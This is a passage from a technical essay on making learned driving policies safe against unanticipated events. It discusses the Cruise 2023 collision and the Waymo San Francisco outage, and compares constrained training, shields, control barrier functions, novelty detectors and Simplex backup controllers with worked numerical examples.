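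All these tests cover only events that researchers anticipated. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that testing can never fully settle the problem of rare scenarios, and that good results in CARLA would not guarantee good results on real roads.

### Responses that cover many events

Optimists about unanticipated events can point out that a car has only a few useful actions, and that for nearly anything in the lane, the right one is to slow down, stop or steer around it. A policy that avoids any occupied space does not need to identify what is in it.

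The 7.2 per cent drop in the table supports this view. The networks had learned something close to "slow down when something is ahead", and this carried over to many unfamiliar objects. Three of the four strongest networks also kept stopping correctly when the researchers covered parts of stop signs with snow or stickers.

The same networks had not learned an equally general rule for steering around obstacles. Their scores fell to between 11 and 23 out of 100 when unfamiliar objects were in the lane, even when the object was large and in full view. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that an occupied lane did not trigger avoidance by itself. The networks reacted instead to cones, warning signs and the standard CARLA vehicles.

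A policy trained by self-play should be more likely to learn the general rule. In the Tartu simulator, every vehicle is a box of random size, ranging from a bicycle to a bus, and the policy loses reward for hitting any of them. During training, it has no cones or warning signs to rely on. It would probably treat a hay bale as another box, if the perception software detects the bale. None of the seven networks tested in *Fail2Drive* was trained by self-play, so the results do not count against this argument.

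Avoiding occupied space can still be the wrong response. Lehman and colleagues mention harmless moving plastic bags, which have troubled self-driving cars. A car that brakes hard for every bag on a motorway risks being hit from behind. The rule also doesn't help with the school bus's arm, which, like the traffic lights on the trailer, matters because of what it means rather than the space it fills.

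Lehman and colleagues set the realistic standard that a system facing something new should succeed or at least fail gracefully. By that standard, a car that slows down and hits an unknown object at 5 kilometres an hour has done fairly well. But whether a car fails gracefully by stopping, pulling over or waiting depends on its surroundings, and in two San Francisco incidents these responses made matters worse.

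### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped for an instant, then drove on for about 6 metres, dragging her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the causes, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

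The driverless car had detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility when planning the car's own path. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the driverless car did. She landed in the driverless car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, at the last moment when braking could have prevented the second impact.

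As the woman tumbled, the software intermittently stopped recognising her as a pedestrian and registered an unknown object. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact because it had detected occupied space ahead. That slowed the car only from about 31 to 30 kilometres an hour. Cruise called the impact unavoidable in its announcement. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either.

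The car behaved much worse after the impact than a person would have. The lidar sensors that the collision-detection system relied on had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the system wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but for a side collision it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car set off again and reached about 12 kilometres an hour.

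Her legs were visible in one of the car's cameras throughout. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting her, because one wheel was turning differently from the others and the software treated this as a fault requiring an immediate stop. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

General responses both helped and harmed in this case. The car braked for occupied space without correctly classifying what was there, though too late to matter much, and a check intended for malfunctions stopped it from dragging a woman any further. But pulling over, which is meant to take a car out of traffic after almost any mishap, added to her injuries.

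The collision shows what kind of event an automated car can fail to handle, but it does not establish that reinforcement learning caused the failure. Exponent attributed the dragging mainly to the car misidentifying the type of collision, with the mislabelled map as a contributing factor. The car also used a neural network to predict how other road users would move, so the incident is not evidence that prediction protects against unanticipated events.

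### The San Francisco power failure of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers had no power at one point, and that driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat junctions with dark lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added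 to the congestion.

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff can answer 50 requests a minute and 60 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait six minutes. Each car has acted sensibly by itself, but testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem caused by many cars doing the same thing at once.

A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were then blocking others. To clear them, staff might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving the fleet information about regional outages so that cars can more decisively cross junctions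 where the traffic lights are out.

Waymo traced the delays to its confirmation procedure, so this incident does not show a failure of reinforcement learning either. It was also only partly unanticipated. Engineers had given the cars a good response to a dark traffic light, but they had not prepared the procedure for an outage covering nearly a third of the city.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, as the outage did, and also block roads with rubble and cut the phone connections the cars need to get help.

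## Constraints and safety filters, and what they must be told in advance

A trained policy returns an action whatever its sensors pick up, so engineers try to rule out dangerous actions. They can limit harm during training, or check each action just before the car carries it out. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) that most methods that give formal guarantees need a model, which most learning methods try to do without. A guarantee therefore requires the description of the world that model-free learning avoided, and it holds only as far as that description is right.

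### A limit on average harm

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a collision penalty competes with progress inside a single reward, and engineers have to guess how large to make it. A constrained Markov decision process separates the two. It adds a cost c, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit b on the total cost. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, state the task in this form:

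maximise the average of Σ γ^t r, subject to the average of Σ γ^t c ≤ b

The usual solution turns the limit back into a penalty, but one whose size adjusts itself. The learner solves

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of the average of [ Σ γ^t r − λ × ( Σ γ^t c − b ) ]

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, unrelated to the λ in PPO, and it sets the penalty for each unit of cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this as ordinary training on the reward r − λc, with a second update that adjusts λ during training. λ rises when the policy exceeds the cost limit and falls when it stays below.

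Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 trips, ignoring discounting. A fast style of driving earns 0.1 points more per trip than a cautious one, but it causes 3 collisions per 1,000 trips instead of 0.5. When the penalty per collision, λ, is 10 points, the fast style still scores higher, so collisions exceed the limit and λ rises. Above λ = 40, the cautious style scores higher. The best policy within the limit is a mixture that drives fast on one trip in five, because this produces exactly one collision per 1,000 trips. This policy satisfies the constraint even though the risk on its fast trips is three times the limit.

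An average limit also does not restrict who bears the risk. If one trip in 100 involves a cyclist, a policy that hit one cyclist in ten and nobody else would stay within the same limit.

Setting the limit to zero can make the constraint impossible to satisfy. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this in building control. Some episodes began with the building already outside the comfortable range, so no policy could bring the violation down to zero, and the multiplier climbed to its ceiling of 100 in all ten runs. A limit above zero would have let the multiplier settle, but it would have limited total discomfort without requiring comfort at every step. A driving simulator that sometimes starts a car too close to an obstacle to stop would cause the same problem.

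In simulated driving, adding a Lagrange multiplier reduces collisions but doesn't bring them close to zero. Hu and colleagues trained policies on a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a stretch of motorway. Ordinary soft actor-critic collided on 25 per cent of drives, and the version with the multiplier on 18 per cent. During 2,000 training episodes, the two collided about 556 and 454 times. The researchers' own method, which adds a learned world model that predicts costs, collided on 6 per cent of drives and 284 times in training. They attribute the remaining violations in constrained methods mainly to a shortage of examples, since a learner that violates the limit less often has fewer violations to learn from.

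A handwritten rule for following other cars collided on 3 per cent of drives through two successive junctions with traffic lights and heavy traffic. The new method had the same collision rate, while the policy with the multiplier collided on 21 per cent of drives. On the long route, however, the rule collided on 32 per cent.

Violations are often much more common during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate during PPO training was 89.8 per cent on CarButton and 46.7 per cent on CarCircle, two simulated car tasks. A different rule for adjusting the multiplier lowered the rates to 50.2 and 21.4 per cent. Such rates rule out the method for a robot or fleet that learns in public.

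The problem can persist after training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes policies that choose how long to wait before the next control update. With a Lagrangian penalty and a cost budget of 0.01, the best saved version of the quadrotor policy had a violation rate of 35.4 per cent, and the final version had 59.35 per cent. The rate was zero when a separate component overrode the actions it predicted would break the rule. That result follows from the design and covers only violations the component can predict.

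### Training for the worst case

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the single simulated world with a stated set of possible worlds. The learner looks for the policy that does best in whichever of them is worst for it:

max over policies, min over p in the set, of the average return under p

Suppose turning across an oncoming car earns 5 points if the driver gives way and loses 10 if not, while waiting earns nothing. If drivers give way 75 per cent of the time, turning is worth 1.25 points on average, so an ordinary learner turns. If the engineers state only that the figure lies between 60 and 90 per cent, the robust learner assumes 60. Turning is then worth −1 point on average, so the robust learner waits.

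This caution can help with some events outside the set, since a car that waits also avoids an oncoming driver who has fallen asleep.

Engineers can try to build the set from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample each action in each state many times and compute an interval for every transition probability. They note that, without a further assumption, no amount of sampling can prove that a transition never occurs. If an action has never led to a given state in 20,000 trials, a 95 per cent interval of the kind they use still allows that transition a probability of up to about 1 in 5,400.

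A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1 per cent and the observed transitions account for more than 99 per cent of the probability, no other transition is possible. This assumption is reasonable in a board game but false on a street, where many events happen less than once in 100 attempts.

Risk-sensitive training keeps one simulated world but changes what the learner maximises. A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst few per cent of trips. Suppose a fast policy earns 10 points on an ordinary trip and loses 1,000 in a crash, which happens once in 1,000 trips. A cautious policy earns 8.5 points every time. The fast policy has the higher average, 8.99 against 8.5, so ordinary training selects it. Over the worst 1 per cent of trips, the fast policy averages −91 and the cautious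 one still earns 8.5, so risk-sensitive training selects the cautious policy.

If the crash happens only once in 100,000 trips, the worst 1 per cent consists almost entirely of ordinary trips. The fast policy averages 8.99 over that 1 per cent and again scores higher. Engineers could average over a smaller share of trips, but the learner would then have fewer to learn from.

Hu and colleagues use a risk measure that depends less on past examples of a crash. They train several world models and combine the predicted cost of an action with the models' uncertainty, which includes how much their predictions differ. This discourages the policy from taking actions whose predicted results vary between models, even if nobody has described the danger. But the models learn from the same simulated traffic, so they may all make the same wrong prediction.

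### Shields built from logical rules

A shield checks each action against a rule that the system must not break. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, a rule might be "the car never enters an occupied cell" or "whenever the light turns red, the car stops within five steps". Engineers also supply a model of everything in the environment that is relevant to the rule.

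A program then marks every state that breaks the rule. Working backwards from these, it marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

In a simple example, a road is divided into cells, and a car can change its speed by one cell per step before it moves. Braking from speed 3 carries the car 2 cells and then 1, so it needs 3 free cells to stop. If the car is travelling at speed 2 with 4 free cells ahead, accelerating to 3 would leave only 1 free cell and make a crash unavoidable, so the shield blocks acceleration. Holding its speed would leave 2 free cells, and braking from speed 2 takes only 1, so the shield allows that.

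The shield needs no information about how the policy works, so it can be used with a large neural network. It can remove forbidden actions before the policy chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. When outcomes are random, a probabilistic shield blocks actions that are too likely to break the rule. Könighofer and colleagues describe a project that used shields to produce the safest agents then available for Atari video games. The project's researchers had to write 43 safety rules for 31 games.

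Software can automate much of the remaining work. In the grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tool generates the model from the environment's program and computes the risk of every action in every state, including a 10 per cent chance of slipping on a tilted tile. Users don't have to write or read the model. The tool can do this only because someone has already programmed the entire environment, and no one has done that for a street.

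When engineers estimate the model from data, its errors carry over into the shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared two kinds of shield in small environments, including a version of Pacman. Shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields that allowed for an interval around each probability met the requirement, but reward was lower. In one Pacman variant, small samples left the intervals too wide to build a shield. The safety figures are rough because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and the researchers averaged over three training runs.

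Standard shields also assume that their model stays correct after release. According to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shield whose assumptions fail may become too conservative, block useful actions or stop the system from ever reaching its goal. For example, a shield that treats an ordinary manhole cover as an occupied cell could leave a car waiting in front of the cover forever.

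Some shields handle a changed environment better. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes one that simulates a few steps ahead to choose among the safe actions. In grid-world tests, it remained robust to changes in the environment without further training, but its guarantee still depends on a safe simulation of that environment.

### Control barrier functions

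Speeds and distances vary continuously, so engineers often replace the marked states with a formula. A control barrier function, h, is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. For a car, h might be the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a required clearance. The safe set contains all states where h is at least zero. For a controller that acts in steps, the condition on each action is

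h(next state) ≥ (1 − β) × h(current state)

where β lies between 0 and 1. With h at 20 metres and β at 0.2, the margin must be at least 16 metres one step later. A margin that starts at or above zero and never shrinks by more than a fifth per step cannot become negative, so the car stays in the safe set. If the policy's action would break the condition, the filter finds the closest action that satisfies it.

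A safety filter works only if some available action satisfies its condition. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, explain how a filter can reach a point where no such action is left. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 15 metres per second, and the filter checks it ten times a second. The car covers 1.5 metres per step, which the condition permits until the margin has shrunk to 7.5 metres. But the car needs almost 19 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so by the time the filter requires braking, the car cannot brake hard enough to stop in time.

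Xu and colleagues solve this with a filter that looks further ahead. At every step, it predicts what would happen if all vehicles braked to a standstill along their routes, and applies the condition to the smallest margin in that prediction. If the car starts in a state from which braking avoids a collision, braking remains an acceptable action at every later step.

They tested the filter on deliberately unsafe policies in simulations of a real roundabout and a real junction. Without a filter, the policies had 1.39 collisions per kilometre, including contact with lane boundaries. Five filters that looked only one step ahead reduced the rate to between 0.25 and 1.22. The new filter prevented all collisions, as did five other filters that checked a braking manoeuvre.

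The filter was just as effective during further training. Policies trained with an ordinary safety reward and no filter collided 2.29 times per kilometre on average, while those trained with the new filter never collided. The filtered policies also lost reward whenever the filter corrected them, so they learned to need it less. When the researchers removed the filter, these policies collided 0.04 times per kilometre, down from 0.89 before the further training.

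The proof behind the zero assumes that vehicles move exactly as a simple set of equations predicts, and that they all cooperate and share their positions, speeds and routes without delay. A human driver who follows too closely meets none of these assumptions, and braking fully in front of him might be the wrong action. Xu and colleagues leave pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers to future work.

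### A braking filter on dry road and on ice

A simpler filter is enough to show what one wrong number can do. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. Half a second passes before its brakes act, and it then slows at 6 metres per second squared. Before it stops, it covers

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

The filter lets the policy hold its speed if the gap to the nearest stationary object is longer than this, and otherwise commands full braking. With a gap of 30 metres, the policy can hold its speed.

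On ice, the same car slows at only 2 metres per second squared, and the distance becomes

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 2) = 7.5 + 56.25 = 63.75 metres

The 30-metre gap is less than half the distance the car needs to stop. The filter keeps approving the car's actions until the gap shrinks to 26.25 metres, then brakes fully. The car hits the object at about 12 metres per second (44 kilometres an hour), even though the filter worked exactly as designed.

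The filter's designers could assume ice all year round, but with a gap of 26.25 metres, the car could then drive no faster than 33 kilometres an hour, even on a dry summer's day. Alternatively, the car could estimate its grip as it drives and adjust the filter to match. Könighofer and colleagues describe filters that adapt to measured disturbances in this way, and note that a sudden increase in disturbance makes the system temporarily unsafe. For example, a car that has measured dry asphalt for an hour still uses that estimate when it reaches the first patch of ice.

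Engineers can correct the filter's value for grip, but the filter cannot account for an object that perception misses. Suppose a hay bale lies 30 metres ahead, but the software registers nothing closer than a lorry 200 metres away. The filter then assumes a gap of 200 metres and approves the planned action, even if it also assumes the road is icy. Likewise, a filter that shared the object list of the driving network TransFuser++ would not have prevented the network's collisions with obstacles it had failed to mark. A filter with its own sensor, set to react to anything solid, has a better chance of preventing such collisions. Even a brief loss of the object matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the delay in carrying out a command may leave too little time to stop.

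### Specifying the harm instead of the cause

People who build filters can answer that engineers need to specify only the harm, not every cause of it. A braking filter does not have to classify a hay bale, just as a policy that avoids any occupied space does not. The filter also works the same way whether the policy chose a dangerous action because of reward hacking, a wrong goal or an unfamiliar input.

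This is a substantial gain. Xu and colleagues also ran their unsafe policies on maps that the policies had not trained on. Without the filter, even the safest policies collided. The filter also prevented every collision on these maps. Its engineers had to describe vehicles, lanes and collisions, but they did not have to predict how the network would fail at an unfamiliar junction.

Engineers can even specify harms that they cannot put into a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag or toppling a pile of objects. A classifier learns to recognise these failures, and a world model predicts which actions would lead to them. The tests included a real arm.

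A program can also learn the warning signs of a harm by itself. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, defined a single failure, collision with a moving obstacle, and let a model-free learner collide freely in a small practice grid. From these episodes, a classifier learned to flag states that could lead to a collision within two steps, with 92 per cent accuracy. In three new grids, a handwritten policy took over in flagged states and either kept the learner still or moved it out of the obstacle's path. The researchers report significantly fewer collisions than with unrestricted exploration, but the practice grid needed dynamics similar to those of the new ones.

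Even with a definition of harm, a safety filter needs a model of the event to predict when the harm will occur. If a mattress is sliding off the roof rack of the car in front, the filter can't apply its definition of "collision" unless it can predict where the mattress will land. A filter that treats the mattress as part of the car will predict that it keeps moving at traffic speed.

A filter could avoid such predictions by assuming that everything around the car will move in the most dangerous way possible, but the car would then hardly move. A pedestrian standing 1.5 metres from the car's path could step into it in three quarters of a second. With the same brakes and delay as before, a car can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 1.5 metres per second or less, so it would have to pass anyone that close at walking pace. Designers therefore assume that people usually stay on the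 pavement and that drivers usually keep to their lanes, and an unanticipated event may be one that breaks these assumptions.

Filters that learn their predictions from data still have this difficulty. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that a world model predicted the robot would go straight from the edge of failure to a safe state once it had entered an unfamiliar situation. A filter that relies on such predictions misses unfamiliar failures, and can also miss ones it has learned to recognise.

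*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes one such filter, whose safety guarantee holds with high probability under three assumptions. The real dynamics must not change abruptly, the model's uncertainty estimates must cover its actual errors, and the distribution of outcomes must be close to a bell curve. According to the paper, these assumptions generally held in its experiments. A tyre meeting ice could violate the first, and a kind of event absent from the data could violate the second. Könighofer and colleagues write that if the dynamics are completely unknown, nobody can guarantee that even the system's first step is safe.

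Some harms are also missing from the list of what the filter forbids. Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 human drivers, recorded at a German roundabout, with their filtered policies. The policies had no collisions over 115 kilometres, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Much of the time saved came from entering sooner. Human drivers had a 50% chance of going first when the next car on the roundabout was 3.89 seconds away, while the policies had the same chance when it was 1.39 seconds away. In one case the other car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. The filter allowed this because it forbids collisions but has no rule about right of way. This may be a reasonable trade-off among cars that share their routes with each other, but a human driver on the roundabout would probably feel that the car had cut in, and might brake too late.

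A filter that checked only for obstacles ahead would also have missed the dragging in the Cruise incident, because the pedestrian was already underneath the car. A rule against collisions would not have applied to the robotaxis that blocked streets during the San Francisco power failure, and a car that passes a stopped school bus breaks such a rule only if it hits a child.

Engineers can add a constraint against each of these harms once they have thought of it, and there are fewer harms to think of than causes. But a rule against blocking the street can conflict with a rule against collisions, and someone then has to decide which takes priority. The following table compares what each method requires with what it provides.

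| Method | What engineers must specify | Guarantee | What breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training with a Lagrange multiplier | A cost for each harm, a limit, and a simulator that produces the harm | In theory, average cost within the limit after enough training; single violations remain possible | Training that stops too early, or a world unlike the simulator |
| Robust training | A set of possible transition probabilities | A minimum average return anywhere in the set, if the learner finds the best policy | A true probability outside the set, or an outcome missing from it |
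| Risk-sensitive training | The share of worst trips to count, and a simulator that produces them | None for any single trip; better results on the worst simulated trips | Not applicable; it gives no protection against crashes the simulator omits |
| Shield with a known model | A logical rule and a model of everything relevant to it | The system keeps the rule, always or with a stated probability | A wrong or outdated model |
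| Shield with sampled probabilities | A logical rule, the possible states, and either the possible transitions or their minimum probability | The system keeps the rule with a stated probability and confidence | A transition missing from the list or rarer than the assumed minimum |
| Control barrier function | A safety margin, equations of motion and the limits of the brakes and steering | The system stays in the safe set if it starts there and a suitable action always exists | Less grip than assumed, an undetected object, or road users who behave differently |
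| Filter with a learned world model | Examples of failure and data on how the world responds | At best a stated probability of safety, under assumptions about the model's errors | Unfamiliar situations in which the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome |

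## Detecting unfamiliar situations and handing over control

Safety filters work as long as the road, the sensors and other people match what the engineers described. A monitor that detected a mismatch could make the car slow down, switch to a simpler controller or call for help. The system must notice that a situation is unfamiliar, judge whether it is dangerous and choose a response, and it can do one of these well and still fail at the others. A plastic bag blowing across a motorway may be unlike anything in the training data, but it is harmless. A child running out from behind a van is dangerous even if the simulator contained thousands of similar cases. When a mattress slides off a roof rack, a monitor may correctly flag it as unfamiliar and dangerous, but the car still has to choose between braking and changing lanes.

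### How a detector scores unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score that should be low for inputs like the training data and high for others. One common score is the disagreement among several networks, say five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training makes their predictions similar on ordinary roads but not necessarily elsewhere, so a wide spread suggests an unfamiliar input. The detector can still miss an unfamiliar input if all the networks make the same mistake on it.

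A reconstruction score uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. After training on ordinary streets, it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar objects badly. The score is the average squared difference between the P pixel values of the original image, I, and those of the rebuilt one, Î:

e = (1/P) × Σ (I − Î)²

A prediction score applies the same idea over time, by comparing what a world model predicted with what the sensors then recorded.

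Density scores estimate how common similar inputs were in training and flag the rare ones. However, some density models rate a nearly blank image as very common, even if it comes from a camera covered in mud.

Engineers can also have a vision-language model describe the scene and judge whether anything in it is odd. This is the most promising way to recognise that traffic lights on a trailer are cargo. But such models are slow, and their descriptions can be wrong, as SimLingo's often were in the *Fail2Drive* tests.

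No detector can work for every kind of novelty, because some new events produce exactly the same inputs as ordinary driving. Examples are the school bus reduced to a box and black ice that the sensors cannot tell from a wet road. If a detector gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of ordinary inputs, it will also flag such an event only 0.1 per cent of the time. This does not rule out good detectors for a specified kind of novelty, such as solid objects in the lane.

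### Missed events and false alarms

The car acts when the score passes a threshold, which engineers have to set. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, a daily total of 600,000 minutes, and the policy meets an event it cannot handle once in 100,000 minutes. A low threshold catches 95 per cent of these events and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of ordinary minutes, while a high threshold catches 60 per cent and gives a false alarm in 0.001 per cent.

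| Per day, across the fleet | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Events missed | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| False alarms | 600 | 6 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 37.5% |

With the low threshold, more than 99 per cent of alarms are false, even though the detector's specifications seem excellent. If the car stops in its lane at every alarm, the false alarms may cause more crashes than the real ones prevent. Even this false-alarm rate is hard to achieve, because a car that checks ten inputs a second must raise no more than about one false alarm per 600,000 inputs.

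Engineers have plenty of ordinary driving data for measuring the false-alarm rate. But they can measure the detection rate only on unusual events they have already thought of, so the 95 per cent detection rate might not hold for unanticipated events, which matter most here.

### An emergency response without a model

In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) used an autoencoder's reconstruction score both to detect an emergency and to choose the response. They trained the autoencoder on obstacle-free streets in the CARLA simulator, then placed one of nine stationary obstacles, such as a vending machine or a motorcycle, in the car's path. A monitor fits a curve to the last 15 scores and extends it seven steps ahead. If at least the last three extrapolated scores exceed a threshold, the monitor takes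 control of the car for 30 steps.

During those steps, it looks for combinations of throttle, brake and steering that slow the rise of the score. It starts by trying varied actions, fits a statistical model to the results, and after about five steps settles on whatever has worked best. This approach assumes that a more familiar view is usually safer.

At 20 kilometres an hour, this method avoided 71 per cent of collisions, compared with 24 per cent for random actions and none for a car that kept driving. In a second test at 30 kilometres an hour, the researchers triggered the response by hand, and the method avoided 69 per cent of collisions, compared with 25 per cent for random actions.

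The alarm came late, when the obstacle was about 8 metres away on average. One likely reason is that the score averages over the whole image, and an object covers a sixteenth as much of the image at 32 metres as at 8. At 20 kilometres an hour, a car covers 8 metres in 1.4 seconds. With a half-second delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared, it would stop in 5.4 metres, so braking fully at every alarm might have worked better than the search. Maguire and colleagues did not compare the two. They wanted to show that reducing unfamiliarity can produce sensible actions without a model, and did not claim that their method was the best way to avoid obstacles.

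Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to safety. In some runs, the car turned towards the next lane, which took the obstacle out of the camera's view and lowered the score. The score would have fallen even if another car had been approaching from behind in that lane, because the only camera faced forwards.

### The Simplex architecture

Many engineers avoid novelty scores and monitor the state of the vehicle instead. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

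- a high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, that nobody has shown to be safe
- a simpler backup controller that can bring the system to safety
- a monitor that decides which of them is in control

A safety filter usually adjusts a single action, whereas a Simplex monitor hands control entirely to a backup controller. In the version that Nesti and colleagues built for a pendulum and a small rover, the neural network runs in one isolated part of the computer, and the monitor and backup run in another. The backup can therefore take over even if the network's software crashes, comes under attack or responds too late.

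The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "recoverable region" for the set of states from which the backup can do so. For a backup that only brakes, the region contains every state in which the braking distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The car in the braking-filter example, travelling at 15 metres per second on a dry road, needs 18.75 metres to stop once its brakes act. If an obstacle is 20 metres ahead and the policy holds its speed for another tenth of a second, the gap will shrink to 18.5 metres. The monitor therefore rejects that action and hands control to the backup.

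In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues' design returns control to the policy once a simulation shows that the policy would not trigger another switch in the near future, or once the vehicle is well clear of the boundary. Without such a margin, control could switch back and forth repeatedly.

Proving that a backup is safe can be difficult for anything more complicated than braking. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a monitor that checks each backup plan as the system runs. Whenever the policy proposes an action, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with that action, such as holding speed for one step and then braking to a standstill. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it keeps the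 system safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the system continues with the last sequence that passed, so it always has a checked plan to follow. In a simulation of F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone let two aircraft collide, while the same networks with this monitor kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

Both designs depend on a model, so the monitor, like a safety filter, can miss an event that the model leaves out. Novelty detection could in principle address this by triggering a handover of control whenever the input looks unfamiliar. Nesti and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it to future work.

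### Real-DRL: learning on the robot with a backup teacher

In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) use the Simplex design, whose development Sha led, to let a robot learn by trial and error in the physical world. They claim that their system assures safety even against "unknown unknowns".

The designers first define a safe set by setting upper and lower limits on quantities the robot can measure. For a four-legged Unitree A1 robot walking indoors, the forward speed had to stay within 0.6 metres per second of the commanded speed, and the body within 12 centimetres of its target height of 24 centimetres.

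The safe set contains a smaller self-learning region, whose limits are those of the safe set multiplied by a number η between 0 and 1. With η at 0.6, the learned policy may control the robot while its speed is within 0.36 metres per second of the command and its height within 7.2 centimetres of the target. When the robot reaches the edge of this region, the trigger hands control to a backup controller that Mao and colleagues call the teacher. The space between the two sets of limits gives the teacher time to act despite delays in the sensors, computer and motors.

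The teacher relies on equations of motion. When the trigger fires, it updates them with the latest sensor readings and chooses a goal between the robot's current state and the ideal one. In the indoor experiment, a robot that was 0.36 metres per second too fast would get the goal of being 0.108 too fast. If e is the difference between the robot's state and this goal, and a is the action, the teacher assumes that

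next e = A × e + B × a + h(e)

Here A and B come from the physics, and h is the part of the motion that the equations do not describe. The teacher then computes a matrix F and takes the action a = F × e. Mao and colleagues prove that if h stays below a stated bound, the robot remains in the safe set, the actions stay within the motors' limits, and the robot returns to the self-learning region. Computing F takes about 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer and 150 on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, so using the Raspberry Pi would delay the teacher by several steps.

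The policy, called the student, stores its own experience and the teacher's corrections separately and learns from both. Each batch of training data contains a larger share of corrections when the robot is closer to its safety limits. This ensures that the student practises recoveries, which would otherwise make up very little of its experience.

### What happened in the experiments

Mao and colleagues first trained a policy in a simulator at a commanded speed of 0.6 metres per second, then ran the real robot at 0.35. The robot left the safe set under an earlier method designed for safe learning, both with a fixed policy and with one that kept learning, but stayed inside it under Real-DRL. The researchers also switched the teacher off to test what the student had learned. After five minutes of practice, split into 20 episodes of 15 seconds, the student walked safely without help.

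They then added disturbances that were not in the student's training: random errors in its actions, a load of about 1.8 kilograms dropped onto the robot's back, kicks, sideways pushes and a computer fault. The robot stayed safe in three combinations of these. The evidence is a video, with no count of trials.

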